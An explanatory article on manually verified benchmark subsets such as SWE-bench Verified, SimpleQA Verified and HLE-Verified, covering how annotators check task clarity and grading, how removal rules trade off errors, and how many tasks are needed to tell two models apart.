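# Manually verified benchmark subsets: how they are checked, how large they must be, and what they can show about AI models

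## What is a manually verified subset, and why release one beside the full benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do. Each task has a grader for deciding whether an answer is correct, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or sometimes a second model. The model's score is the share of tasks it passes. Creators usually gather tasks in bulk from web forums, code archives or paid contributors, and some turn out to be unclear or wrongly graded. A manually verified subset consists of tasks that people have checked one by one and found sound. The full set is the whole benchmark as first released.

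### One task and its hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and jointly maintain code. Users report bugs or request features in short texts called issues. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests to check that the problem is gone. SWE-bench gives the model the issue and the code from before the fix, and the model must write its own change.

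One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes the issue text, which reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` and gives a few lines of code that trigger the crash. The model never sees the grader, whose main part for this task is a line that SymPy's developers added along with their own fix: `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`. This line fails on the old code because the function crashes, and it passes after a successful repair.

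SWE-bench labels tests of this kind FAIL_TO_PASS. PASS_TO_PASS tests already passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, so that a model gets no credit for fixing one bug while introducing another. A task has about 121 tests on average, nine of them FAIL_TO_PASS. The model resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. A model that resolves 166 of 500 tasks therefore scores 33.2%.

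Jimenez and colleagues built the set with almost no manual review. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. Each task record on the SWE-bench site includes the developers' own fix, so at least one solution is known to pass. The pipeline has no step that checks whether a different, equally good solution would also pass.

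OpenAI gives an example of a faulty task. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that one function ignores its `copy` parameter and asked if they were missing something. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) in one exact wording, including the version numbers. The developers chose that wording in a discussion the model cannot read. The task lacks clarity because its text omits information a competent solver needs to pass. It also lacks grading accuracy because the grader rejects correct answers, and either problem alone is enough to make a task faulty.

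### Reasons for a small checked set

Faulty tasks distort the absolute score. If a share *f* of the tasks is impossible to pass, a model that solves a share *p* of the sound tasks scores *p*(1 − *f*), and even a perfect model scores only 1 − *f*. This may matter little to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better, but it matters a good deal to someone who needs the score itself. OpenAI needed the score itself in 2024 because it used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities, where an underestimate could hide a risk.

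In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on the 500. If impossible tasks accounted for the whole rise, about 52% of the full set would have to be impossible. That is probably too high, because OpenAI acknowledges that the 500 tasks are also somewhat easier on average. But a shift towards easier tasks would not explain the whole rise either, because OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain the most tasks.

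An older benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), allows a tighter comparison. It contains 974 short Python exercises written by crowdworkers. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) inspected part of it by hand, rewrote the exercises they found inadequate, and ran their models on the same 100 exercises before and after editing. They had changed 71 of the 100, and the largest model's score rose from 63% to 79%. Not all of this gain came from removing unfairness. Most of the wording changes they examined added detail, which makes an exercise easier as well as clearer, and nine of the 38 exercises where results differed between versions had not been edited. But both versions contain the same tasks, so a change in selection cannot explain the gain.

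Benchmark makers verify a subset rather than the whole benchmark mostly because checking takes skilled people a long time. For SWE-bench Verified, three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, about 5,100 reviews in all, and the remaining 595 tasks of the full set went unreviewed. Finding reviewers can also be hard. For its *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025), the software company Shortcut tested spreadsheet professionals before hiring them to check tasks, and only about one in five qualified.

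Running the tasks also costs money, and agents are expensive to run. To attempt a SWE-bench task, a model typically works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. Every step requires at least one paid call to the model, and each call includes the conversation so far. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-step coding run that changed only one line of source code, and that change was in place by step 23. It also reports prices collected from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on which of three frontier models was used. At the same price per task, the full set of 2,294 would cost between $3,300 and $4,300.

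A team developing an agent pays this cost again after every change to the prompt, the scaffold or the model, perhaps dozens of times, so an even smaller subset is appealing. SWE-bench Verified Mini contains 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB, according to EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, a page in the manual of a benchmarking toolkit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used it in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* as one of their two software-engineering tests. In that project, they ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in total.

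*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $163 and a maximum of $1,600 for one run on the 50 tasks, based on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's published figures. These costs seem high for a tenth of the tasks, partly because the models and scaffolds differ from those behind the $715 to $935, and partly because the published figures ignore caching, the discount that providers give on text a model has already processed. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recomputed the costs from the logs, and one run with a published cost of $489 came to $42. Over the 48 tasks that all complete runs shared, the most accurate run cost $171, and a cheaper, less accurate one cost $34. The recomputed figures are probably the better starting point for a subset's budget.

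### Other kinds of smaller set

Several other things go by similar names, and most of them save money without making the score any more trustworthy.

If a third of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, about a third of the tasks in a random subset will be faulty too. Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of SWE-bench in some of their tests, for budget reasons, and that quarter was no cleaner than the rest. The 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini count as verified because they come from a set that had already been checked, although nobody checked them again. Sources differ on how its creator chose them. The leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* calls it a random subset, while EvalScope describes a careful selection that matches the full set of 500 in difficulty and pass rates. This matters when calculating a margin of error, because the usual formulas assume a random draw.

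Creators also pick tasks to make a benchmark easier or harder. SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from early 2024, was selected by rules, with no person reviewing each task. The rules exclude issues with fewer than 40 words, issues with images or outside links, fixes that touch more than one file, and tests that check error messages. Some of these rules plausibly remove unclear tasks. Lite also appears to be easier than the full set. In August 2024, the top agents scored 43% on Lite and 20% on the full set, and excluding every fix that spans several files would be expected to make the tasks easier. OpenAI describes Lite as a selection made to be easier, although the SWE-bench team's page on Lite presents it as preserving the full set's difficulty range.

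GPQA Diamond, by contrast, is selected partly for difficulty. It is a subset of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The experts' agreement helps check the answer key, but the non-expert requirement tests difficulty, so a sound question is dropped if too many non-experts answer it correctly.

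Other researchers use an algorithm to choose a small set of tasks that predicts a model's ranking on the full benchmark. Ndzomga, for example, keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Such a rule uses only past results, without checking the tasks themselves. It would discard an impossible task, because every agent fails it, but it could easily keep a task whose grader rejects half of all correct answers.

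Making a corrected set takes the same close reading as making a verified subset, but its makers fix faulty tasks where they can and keep them. The word "verified" is used for both kinds of set. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by selection, dropping the tasks that failed its check, while Austin and colleagues "manually inspected, edited, and pruned" the hand-verified part of MBPP. When a subset is purely a selection, anyone with old task-by-task results on the full set can work out a model's score on the subset without running it again, provided that the grading setup has not changed. The old results no longer apply once the wording or the answer key has changed.

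SpreadsheetBench Verified combines checking, correction and deliberate selection for difficulty. Shortcut, which makes its own spreadsheet agent, produced it with the creators of SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 tasks from Excel forums. The reviewers removed 216 tasks and modified 382 of the remaining 696. The original creators then removed another 296 as too easy, leaving 400. Shortcut warns that these 400 may still be easier overall than the original set, because clearer instructions help the solver. The published counts do not show whether this effect outweighs the removal of easy tasks.

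A task's absence from SWE-bench Verified doesn't prove that the task is faulty. OpenAI's reviewers rejected 68.3% of the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks they reviewed, roughly 1,160, which left about 540. To get down to 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour and drew the rest at random. A task can therefore be missing because reviewers rejected it, because nobody reviewed it, or because it wasn't picked in the final draw.

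| Release | Full set | Subset | What people checked | What "verified" amounts to | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2,294 | 500 | Clarity of the issue text, fairness of the tests | Selection | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Lite | 2,294 | 300 | Nothing task by task; automatic rules | Not a verified subset | SWE-bench |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 500 | 50 | Nothing new; relies on the check of the 500 | Inherited selection | *SWE-bench Verified Mini* |
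| MBPP, hand-verified part | 974 | 426 | Clarity, standard function format, match between text and tests | Repair and removal | Austin and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 448 | 198 | Answer key, through two experts solving each question | Selection, also for difficulty | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 912 | 400 | Instructions, starting files, expected outputs | Repair and removal, then removal of easy tasks | Shortcut |

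Some of these counts vary by version. The MBPP file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has 427 hand-verified exercises, one more than Austin and colleagues reported. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports an extended version of GPQA with 546 questions.

Developers sometimes intend a verified subset to replace the full benchmark. OpenAI announced SWE-bench Verified as a replacement for both the original SWE-bench test set and SWE-bench Lite, but the SWE-bench leaderboard still lists all three. A score reported for a subset may also leave out some of its tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. These omissions probably have little effect on scores. Epoch AI calculated that leaving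 out its 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

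## How do people check that a task is clear and its grading accurate?

People hired to check tasks are usually called annotators. An annotator reads a task as a solver would, then compares it with its grader. The check behind SWE-bench Verified is the best to study closely because OpenAI published the annotators' instructions, their individual labels and the rule for combining those labels.

### The 2024 check of SWE-bench

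OpenAI worked with 93 developers experienced in Python to label the 1,699 tasks, which it drew at random from the full set. To take part, candidates had to pass a test built on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had already labelled with particular care. Annotators did not need to know a project's code beforehand, but they had time to study it. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this kind of check, estimates that the labelling took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review.

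OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* require the annotator to first read the issue text, imagining being an experienced engineer who can see the code but cannot ask anyone for clarification. The annotator may not use outside links or the discussion below the issue, because the model won't see them. After rating the text for clarity, the annotator studies the developers' fix and the new tests, and judges whether every reasonable solution would pass. The annotator must explain each rating in at least 100 characters.

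| Label | Clarity of the issue text | Fairness of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | The tests accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible reading | The tests accept most correct solutions and may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | The text is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like | The tests may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
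| 3 | The request is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than the issue describes |

Labels 2 and 3 count as severe. The annotator also estimates how long a fix would take, reports any other major problem, and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

Annotators study the pull request, which contains the fix, before they read the issue. Someone who already knows the solution can easily find a vague issue clear, so the clarity ratings may be somewhat generous.

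The SymPy task about the `kernS` crash passed easily, scoring 0 on both scales in OpenAI's published annotation, because the test uses exactly the input reported in the issue.

The instructions use scikit-learn task 14520, about an ignored `copy` parameter, as the example of a 2 for clarity and a 3 for tests. A solver must first decide whether there is a bug, and could then reasonably make the function obey the parameter, remove the parameter, or keep it and warn users that it does nothing. The solver can identify the function and the parameter from the text, which is perhaps why the task rates a 2 and not a 3 for clarity, but can't tell which response the developers want. They chose the warning, and the test requires their exact wording. Either label alone would have excluded the task.

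OpenAI reports that annotators flagged 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks for unclear text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Including tasks flagged for other reasons, 68.3% were removed. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4% but only 68.3% of tasks were removed, at least 31.1% of tasks must have had both flags, which is about four in five of those with unclear text. A requirement missing from the text often turns up in the tests, which is probably why the overlap is so large. But at least 22.8% of tasks were flagged for unfair tests and not for unclear text, and an annotator who read only the issue text would have missed these.

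### When one objection is enough

When a task's three annotators disagreed, OpenAI used the most severe label, so it removed a task with clarity labels of 0, 0 and 2. OpenAI acknowledges that this rule discards some good tasks, but accepts this to have more confidence in the rest.

A simple calculation shows how large the loss could be. Suppose three annotators judge each task independently, and each wrongly flags a sound task with probability *f* and catches a faulty one with probability *d*. If a single flag removes a task, a sound task survives with probability (1 − *f*)³ and a faulty one is removed with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)³. With *f* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.6, 51% of sound tasks survive and 94% of faulty ones are removed.

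Under majority voting, where at least two of the three must object, a sound task is lost with probability 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³, or about 10%. Replacing *f* with *d* gives the probability that a faulty task is caught, which is only 65%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 tasks, of which 440 are faulty.

| Rule | Sound tasks kept (of 560) | Faulty tasks kept (of 440) | Faulty share of what remains |
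|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 448 | 176 | 28% |
| Majority of three | 502 | 155 | 24% |
| Worst label of three | 287 | 28 | 9% |

With 440 faulty tasks, the worst-label rule keeps 31.5% of the total, close to the 31.7% that remained after OpenAI's check. A removal rate of 68.3% is therefore compatible with a fault rate of 44%, in which case about 40% of the discarded tasks would be sound. The values of *f* and *d* are invented, so 44% is not an estimate of SWE-bench's true fault rate.

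The model's weak point is its assumption that annotators detect faults independently. Some faults are obvious, while others require knowledge of the project that none of the three annotators may have. Suppose *d* is 0.9 for half of the faulty tasks and 0.3 for the other half. The average is still 0.6, but the worst-label rule now catches 83% of faulty tasks instead of 94%, so nearly three times as many are missed. Adding annotators would only slowly improve detection in the harder half, and each one would cause more sound tasks to be discarded. With five annotators and the original values, only 33% of sound tasks would be kept.

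Which rule is better depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for strictness in *HLE-Verified*, a checked version of a difficult exam for AI models, because a faulty task left in can bias every comparison made with the set, while leaving out a sound task mainly narrows the range of subjects and difficulty. This argument is convincing when enough tasks remain, as they did for OpenAI, which needed 500 and had about 540 left. It is less convincing if annotators object more often to unusual or complicated tasks, because removing those tasks changes what the benchmark measures. Oliva and colleagues used the majority label when they used OpenAI's annotations as a reference for their automated checker, so the same reviews can produce two different lists of sound tasks.

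### What agreement between annotators measures

Benchmark makers often report how much their annotators agreed. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never look at the tasks. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, corrects for this. It equals (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

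In *DiagEval* (2026), a paper on automated software testing, two test engineers judged whether AI-generated programs met their requirements, and agreed on 611 of 662, or 92.3%. But both gave one of the two verdicts much more often than the other, so chance alone would have produced 71.0% agreement. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of 0.213/0.290, or about 0.73, which is still fairly good agreement but weaker than 92.3% suggests.

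The figures for SWE-bench are far lower. Oliva and colleagues used OpenAI's published labels to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works with any number of annotators. They report 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for clarity, though the same paper gives 0.21 for clarity elsewhere. By the convention they follow, a value below about 0.67 indicates poor agreement.

They also tried the procedure themselves. Seven software-engineering researchers applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection, with two people on each task. They first spent a week studying OpenAI's published annotations, and they met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. Over seven weeks and about 882 hours of work, weekly agreement never reached 0.67. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 on whether tasks were clear, and from slightly below zero to 0.39 on the tests. Agreement on tests was highest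 in a week when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest when the team met an unfamiliar project. Lack of project knowledge therefore seems to explain part of the disagreement. In a survey of benchmark flaws, *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note that annotators in many fields disagree despite guidelines and extensive training.

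The surviving tasks can be mostly sound even when annotators often disagree. In the model above, any two annotators agree on 61% of tasks, and the chance-corrected figure is only 0.17, lower than either of OpenAI's. Yet the worst-label rule still cuts the faulty share from 44% to 9%. It removes so many tasks because one annotator's flag is enough to reject a task, and annotators often flag different ones. Low agreement does make the label on any single rejected task less reliable, because three other annotators might well have accepted the task.

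Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they share a misconception. High agreement also doesn't measure how many tasks are good. In the MiroMind Team's *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, three annotators judged whether sample queries were legitimate research tasks (kappa 0.81) and whether they really needed a web search (kappa 0.76). By majority vote, 92% of the queries passed, so the annotators' agreement included rejecting some queries as unsuitable.

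### Graders that accept wrong answers

The 2024 check concentrated on tests that reject correct solutions and gave less attention to tests that accept bad ones. The main question about tests in the instructions is whether all reasonable solutions would pass. Label 3 mentions tests that are too broad, but its explanation covers only tests that penalise correct work. Annotators could use "other issues", a yes-or-no question with an optional text field, to report tests that a bad solution would pass. OpenAI gives easily gamed tests as an example of what belonged there, but an annotator who never considered that possibility would have answered no.

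The two errors also affect scores differently. Impossible tasks lower every score by the same proportion, while tasks that accept wrong answers raise weaker models' scores more. If wrong answers always pass on a share *w* of the tasks, a model that truly solves a share *p* scores *p* + *w*(1 − *p*). With *w* = 0.1, a model that solves 30% scores 37% and one that solves 80% scores 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 45.

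The evaluation group METR relied on the one-sided check in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked project maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and assumed they would reject any that had failed. METR considered this assumption fairly safe, partly because the 2024 annotators had screened for tests that reject valid fixes. It could not assume that maintainers would accept every fix that passed, and they would not have merged many of them. Some of those fixes may still have solved the issue, since maintainers also care about code quality.

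To find a lax test, an annotator has to think of a plausible but incomplete solution and work out whether any test would fail it. Comparing the tests with the developers' fix doesn't help, because the fix passes. OpenAI made lax tests an explicit category in a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. The engineers formed their own view from the task, the tests and the reference fix before they saw any machine analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They chose lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%. No other category showed such a large difference, which suggests that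 lax tests are especially easy to overlook. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so they could not catch any lax tests that the filter had missed.

### Criteria for other kinds of task

Factual questions must also be clear and accurately graded, although they have no hidden tests. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required each question to have a single indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the question has to ask for the city or the company. Each answer must also be supported by evidence from a web page and stay the same over time. A question about a television character's partner, for example, must name the season.

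Unlike the SWE-bench check, their method had a second person answer each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched. The sources also had to come from at least two different websites. Answering independently will often expose a mistake that an annotator might approve if shown a plausible answer. The method still fails when both people trust the same wrong source. It is also harder to apply to software, where solving a task independently could take a developer hours.

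Google researchers later cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), mostly removing questions for reasons other than faults. They removed 1,662 that shared a source with another question or closely resembled one. The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for instance. They removed another 809 because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and 637 to balance topics and answer types. The two checks for ambiguity or conflicting sources removed only 145 questions. A final step removed 73 that were too easy for leading models.

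Those 145 were 12% of the 1,218 questions that had reached that stage, far above the error rate of about 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the original set. The later check may have been stricter, but selection probably also contributed. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Models also appear to fail a question when its answer key is wrong, so selecting for difficulty tends to concentrate faulty tasks. It is therefore safer to check for faults after this selection than before it.

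Haas and colleagues also corrected the grading, in which a second AI model compares each response with the answer key. They had this model grade the same responses ten times and read the cases where its verdicts varied most. Numerical answers were one source of problems, because the old instructions required a match to the last significant figure. The new key includes a range of acceptable answers. For a question about United Nations volunteers, for example, it lists 8,282 and allows any number from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

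Tasks written by a model need a broader check, because no real user ever had the problem they describe. SkillGenBench measures how well AI systems can turn code or long documents into reusable instructions for other AI agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, manually inspected 678 candidate tasks against five criteria:

- Moderate difficulty: the task requires real use of the source material, which must contain enough to solve it.
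- Clear specification: the text states the inputs, outputs, constraints and boundary conditions.
- Quantitative evaluability: tests or defined measures can decide the result without subjective judgement.
- Sufficient coverage: the tests include normal, unusual and deliberately awkward cases.
- Test-case quality: the tests agree with the reference answer, and nothing in the task gives the answer away.

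The coverage criterion addresses graders that accept wrong answers, since tests limited to ordinary inputs will pass careless solutions. A task had to meet all five criteria, and 187 (27.6%) did. Zhou and colleagues sent repairable tasks back for revision and discarded the others. The share of tasks that failed is not comparable to the fault rate for SWE-bench, because a clear and well-graded task could fail for being too easy.

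Long reports are harder still to grade, because good ones can differ widely. In *DeepSynth-Eval*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask models to write survey articles and grade the articles against checklists of facts drawn from published surveys. Six computer scientists reduced 322 machine-generated tasks to 129 in a first round of screening and editing, and to 96 in a second. They found that some requests were so detailed that a model could infer the checklist from them. Other checklists contained ticks and crosses copied from tables without the context needed to interpret them.

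### Every task or a random sample

Some benchmark makers check only a sample. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,859 programming tasks generated with the help of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Three experts reviewed 300 randomly chosen tasks, 100 from one part of the benchmark and 200 from the other. They marked each task as valid or not, and the reported validity rate was 89.1%.

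If that is a share of tasks, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 86% and 93%. The full benchmark would then contain roughly 140 to 270 faulty tasks. Checking a sample helps estimate how reliable the full benchmark is, but it doesn't identify the faulty tasks outside the sample, so the full benchmark remains unverified.

The figure also depends on how the three opinions were combined, which Wang and colleagues do not explain. It matches 802 favourable labels out of 900, but not a whole number of valid tasks out of 300, since 267 would give 89.0% and 268 would give 89.3%. If it is an average over labels, the 98 unfavourable labels could belong to between 33 and 98 tasks. Applying the worst-label rule to the same reviews would then give a validity rate between 67% and 89%.

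Sampling is most useful after a full check, to measure what the check missed. Wei and colleagues did this for SimpleQA. After two people had agreed on every answer, a third answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, while the third person had given an incomplete answer or misread a source in 13. The other 28 revealed real problems with the question or the answer key, which is the basis for the estimated error rate of about 3%. OpenAI reported no such follow-up for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its later audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found faults that the 2024 annotators had missed.

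### Repairing a task instead of discarding it

Discarding most of a benchmark is wasteful when faults are common and good tasks are expensive to write. This is true of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields. Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba kept 668 of the questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain.

Reviewers judged three parts of each question separately. The problem must be consistent and contain enough information for a unique or properly qualified solution. The answer must be correct, including its units and format. The rationale, a worked solution supplied with the question, must be logically sound and lead to the answer. Outside experts reviewed all three parts, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts then made the decision. A question entered the unchanged group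 only if positive evidence showed that its problem and answer were right. This standard is higher than that of SWE-bench Verified, where a task qualified if nobody objected.

Two independent teams each proposed repairs, first to the problem, then to the worked solution and finally to the answer. Internal experts chose one version or combined them, making as few edits as possible. The repaired question had to test the same thing as before, and if that was impossible, the team marked it as unrepairable. Repairs were limited to five fields where experts can settle what is correct, including mathematics and chemistry. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so the total is not a count of wrongly graded questions.

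Some repairs are uncontroversial. One chemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so no combination of protein and lipid could match the stated total, and the team corrected the numbers. A repair to a question about speculative decoding is more debatable. In this technique, one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what share of the draft the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The repaired answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. Zhai and colleagues treat the original answer as a confusion of theory with hardware. But the question's author may have meant to test knowledge of that hardware effect, in which case the repair changed what the question measures.

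Using AI models to repair questions carries another risk. The prompt for one repair step includes earlier model responses to the question. If those responses influence the new answer key, the key may shift towards the answers models tend to give, and scores will rise whether or not the new answer is correct. To try to prevent this, Zhai and colleagues treat model output only as supporting evidence, even when models agree, and leave the final decision to human experts. A stronger safeguard would be to have new experts answer a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the key, as Wei and colleagues did for SimpleQA.

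## How many tasks are needed to tell two models apart?

The size of SWE-bench Verified depended on how many tasks passed the check. About 540 did, and OpenAI kept 500 of them. Its announcement doesn't include a power calculation, which would estimate how small a difference between two models the set could reveal. Adding the 40 or so tasks it left out would reduce the random error in a score by less than 4%. Splitting the 500 into smaller groups has a much larger effect on that error. OpenAI's labels mark 196 tasks as easy (under 15 minutes) and 45 as hard (over an hour), and a score on 45 tasks is too imprecise to tell most models apart.

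### Random error in one score

A model that solves 70% of one set of tasks would probably score a little higher or lower on another set of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's measured score and the score it would get on the whole supply.

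Its formula takes two steps. A single task gives 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root gives

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model that solves 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.21/500), or 2.0 percentage points. The measured score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time, which here means within about four points. Because the number of tasks is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

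Real results fit the formula well. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) took the published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified and repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 tasks at random. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across draws. The formula gives 7.2 for a system that solves 70% of the tasks.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt different tasks, the difference between their scores contains the random error of both. For two models that score near 70% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which means giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results on each one. Some tasks are hard for nearly every model, so much of the random error from the choice of tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out.

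The table shows an invented comparison on 500 tasks.

| | Model B solves it | Model B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A solves it | 290 | 60 | 350 |
| Model A fails | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

Model A solves 70% of 500 tasks and model B solves 66% of the same tasks. The 400 tasks on which they had the same result don't help decide which is better. Of the other 100, A solves 60 and B solves 40. Let *d* be the share of tasks that exactly one model solves, here 20%. The variance of the difference on a single task is *d* minus the square of the average difference, or 0.20 − 0.04² = 0.198. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. Someone who saw only the two totals would have to use a larger standard error, 2.9 points, and would get an interval from −1.8 to 9.8.

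McNemar's test uses only the 100 tasks where the results differ. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 5.7% of the time. That is slightly over the usual 5% threshold, although the interval above narrowly excludes zero. Both results are weak evidence that A is better. With the same proportions on 50 tasks, A would win six to four, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 75% of the time.

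Someone planning an evaluation needs to know in advance what size of gap the set can reveal. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test will find significant in at least 80% of cases, if it also raises a false alarm in only 5% of cases where there is no gap. The gap must be 1.96 standard errors to reach significance, plus another 0.84 to get there 80% of the time, so

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*).

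| Tasks | Standard error of one score at 70% | Minimum detectable difference, separate tasks | Minimum detectable difference, same tasks, *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 25.7 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 2,294 (full SWE-bench) | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the last row ignores faulty tasks, which shrink the gap itself. One run of each model on SWE-bench Verified will usually detect a six-point gap but often miss a three-point gap. On 50 tasks, *d* = 20% means that the two models' results differ on only ten tasks. One model would have to win at least nine of those ten to show a difference, because ten coin flips give a split at least as uneven as eight to two 11% of the time.

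A *d* of 20% is realistic for models that solve about 70% of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the per-task difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's result. This held for agents on SWE-bench Verified. A variance of *p*(1 − *p*) implies a *d* of about 21% at a score of 70%, 25% at 50% and 9% at 90%. On 500 tasks, the minimum detectable difference would be 6.3 points for two models near 50% and 3.8 points for two near 90%.

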